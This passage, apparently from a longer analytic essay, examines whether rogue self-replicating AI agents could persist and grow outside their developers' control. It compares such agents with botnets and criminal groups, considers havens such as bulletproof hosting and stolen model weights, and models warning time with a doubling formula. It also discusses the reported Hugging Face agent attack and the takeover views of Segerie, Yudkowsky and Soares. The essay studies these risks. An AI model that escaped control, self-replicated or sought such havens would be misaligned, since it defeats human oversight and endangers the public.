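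Evidence on whether current models have good research ideas is mixed. Clark describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 tackled the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. It handled the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both attempts, partly because it stuck to unpromising approaches. He also reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. However, people had chosen those problems, and checking a proof is easier than judging whether a research direction is promising.

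A rogue AI might also improve without doing any research. It could switch to better public models as they came out, or steal a private one. But it would risk replacing itself with a model that didn't share its aims. Passing on its notes and instructions might reduce that risk.

The companies' lead also lasts only as long as they keep improving their models. If governments paused AI development because it had become too dangerous, a rogue AI that continued to improve could catch up. In the 2024 thread where Segerie and Wijk disagreed, one participant guessed that powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. Another replied that a world able to pause AI companies could also easily throttle rogue AIs. That is probably true of large rogue operations, but a government would have to find a rogue AI before stopping it, while companies have addresses and employees.

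The most important difference between an AI and a botnet is probably the effect of time at large. How much this matters depends on whether a small operation can improve much without large data centres, which nobody has tested.

### No passport and no body

Arrests have been one of the more effective ways to stop human groups. They ended the Kelihos botnet and helped end many of the armed groups in RAND's study. But nobody can arrest an AI, and deleting one copy doesn't affect the others.

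Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technologies, told reporters that an agent that moved to hardware outside its developer's control might pay for its own service, or the people paying might not know it was there. "They can't unplug you," he said, according to Gulf News.

But an AI also lacks the protections that human fugitives have. Russia's ban on extraditing its citizens would not cover a program on a server in Moscow, and an AI has no relatives to shield it, as the father-in-law of Evil Corp's leader shielded that group. A suspect in most countries gets a lawyer and a trial, whereas a hosting company that discovers a rogue AI can delete it the same day. A customer who is unknowingly running the AI can unplug it as soon as somebody tells her. Anyone who buys chips or rents an office for the AI can go to prison.

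Some havens don't depend on citizenship. The bulletproof hosts that rented servers to StealC's operators would presumably also rent to an AI that paid, and a government might shelter an AI it found useful.

Police could not arrest a rogue AI, but this may give it little advantage over the alleged heads of LockBit, GameOver Zeus and Evil Corp, who were already out of reach. Without a friendly government, it would also lack much of the protection they got from the country they lived in. It would have a much larger advantage over the operators of Emotet or Kimwolf, at least some of whom lived where police could reach them.

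### A point of no return

People who agree that a rogue AI could persist still disagree about what would happen next. Much of the disagreement is about growth, whether in the number of copies or in the ability of each one.

Segerie's argument depends only on growth in the agents' ability, since he expected their number to level off. For selection to make the survivors strong enough to take over, their ability has to keep rising for as long as they survive and eventually outpace whatever their opponents do.

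Selection among notes and tools probably can't achieve that while the underlying model stays the same, so the agents would have to retrain themselves, build successors or get better models from elsewhere. If their ability also levelled off, people might never delete the last copy, but they would face a nuisance rather than a loss of control.

In May 2024 Segerie guessed that there might be six months left, or five years. He wanted a treaty against proliferation before then.

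### A warning that people can act on

A persistent AI might instead be useful, as a visible demonstration of what can go wrong. This requires growth that is fast enough to alarm people and slow enough to leave them time. Let *A* be the number of copies at which governments take the problem seriously, *K* the number beyond which they can no longer reverse its growth, and *d* the doubling time. The time they have to act is then

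T = d · log₂(K/A)

If *A* is 1,000 and *K* is a million (both invented), the number has to double about ten times to get from *A* to *K*. If it doubles every six months, governments have about five years, which is enough to pass laws and secure a good deal of hardware. If it doubles every week, they have about ten weeks. If the number never reaches *A*, they get no warning. One forum user predicted in 2026 that an AI nobody could eradicate would exist by the end of the year and that hardly anyone's life would change.

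The summer of 2026 offers some evidence of how people react. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*. After the attack, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, by Babel's count, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists or co-founders of OpenAI and Google. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development.

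An incident that did fairly little damage was followed by a serious request from influential people. But many of them were probably worried already, and they asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown. According to Babel, President Trump thought a smart president would keep everyone safe. The attack also lasted only days. An AI that survived for years could keep reminding people of the danger, or they could get used to it, as they have to botnets.

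Some people have suggested that defences against the first self-replicating agents should not be too good, so that the public becomes properly alarmed. This seems like a bad idea even apart from the harm to victims. If it came out that someone could have stopped the agents and chose not to, the public would have good reason to distrust the warning.

### The wrong lesson from weak systems

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a clear AI disaster would almost have to come from a fairly weak system, because an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people a chance to shut it down. The public would therefore see the failures of weak systems and might draw conclusions that don't apply to strong ones.

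For example, a terrorist might trick an AI into helping with a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the model was too stupid to notice the trick and that they should build smarter ones.

This view depends on AI ability growing in a jump, or mainly inside AI companies, so that rogue agents at large are a poor basis for predicting what comes next. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a jump to human evolution, since primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. If ability rose smoothly among agents in the wild, people would learn something from each failure about the next, slightly stronger agent.

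Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that shocks make governments behave sensibly. They argue that the mere possibility that COVID came from a laboratory accident should have been enough to end the riskiest research on viruses, but such research largely continued. But they suggest that politicians who were prepared could use a minor AI disaster to ban the development of superintelligence. Their precedent is the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the September 11 attacks because some officials already wanted to, even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks.

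It can be hard to tell which lesson from an incident is the wrong one, as the Hugging Face attack shows. Gulf News reports that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the attack an example of negligence rather than of a highly capable AI going rogue. His view implies that companies should build better test environments. That lesson is very likely correct for this incident, and it would be wrong only if a later model could escape a well-built test environment.

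*If Anyone Builds It* contrasts AI companies with NASA, whose engineers traced the fatal Apollo 1 fire to a probable cause and then built spacecraft that reached the moon. The contrast is slightly unfair to the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who reconstructed in detail how the agents found one another and got in. But they could not explain what inside the model caused this behavior the way an engineer can explain a wiring fault.

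| View | Number of copies | Ability of each copy | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of no return | May level off | Keeps rising and eventually outpaces defenders | Agents that survive for years without becoming more capable |
| Useful warning | Rises visibly, but over months or years | Rises slowly | A doubling time of days, or a population too small for anyone to care about |
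| Wrong lesson | Matters little | Jumps, or rises mainly inside AI companies | Strict limits on advanced AI after an incident with weak agents |

So far, AI ability has grown mainly through new models from AI companies. Anthropic's models, for example, became far better within a year at copying an AI onto another machine, and no rogue AI contributed to that. If this continues, a rogue AI that can switch models would improve in steps, each time somebody published better weights. It might be a harmless nuisance for three years and then become dangerous within weeks of a single release, so its early record would be very poor evidence about its later behavior. Unless someone stole the weights, people would still control the timing of these steps by deciding which models to publish.
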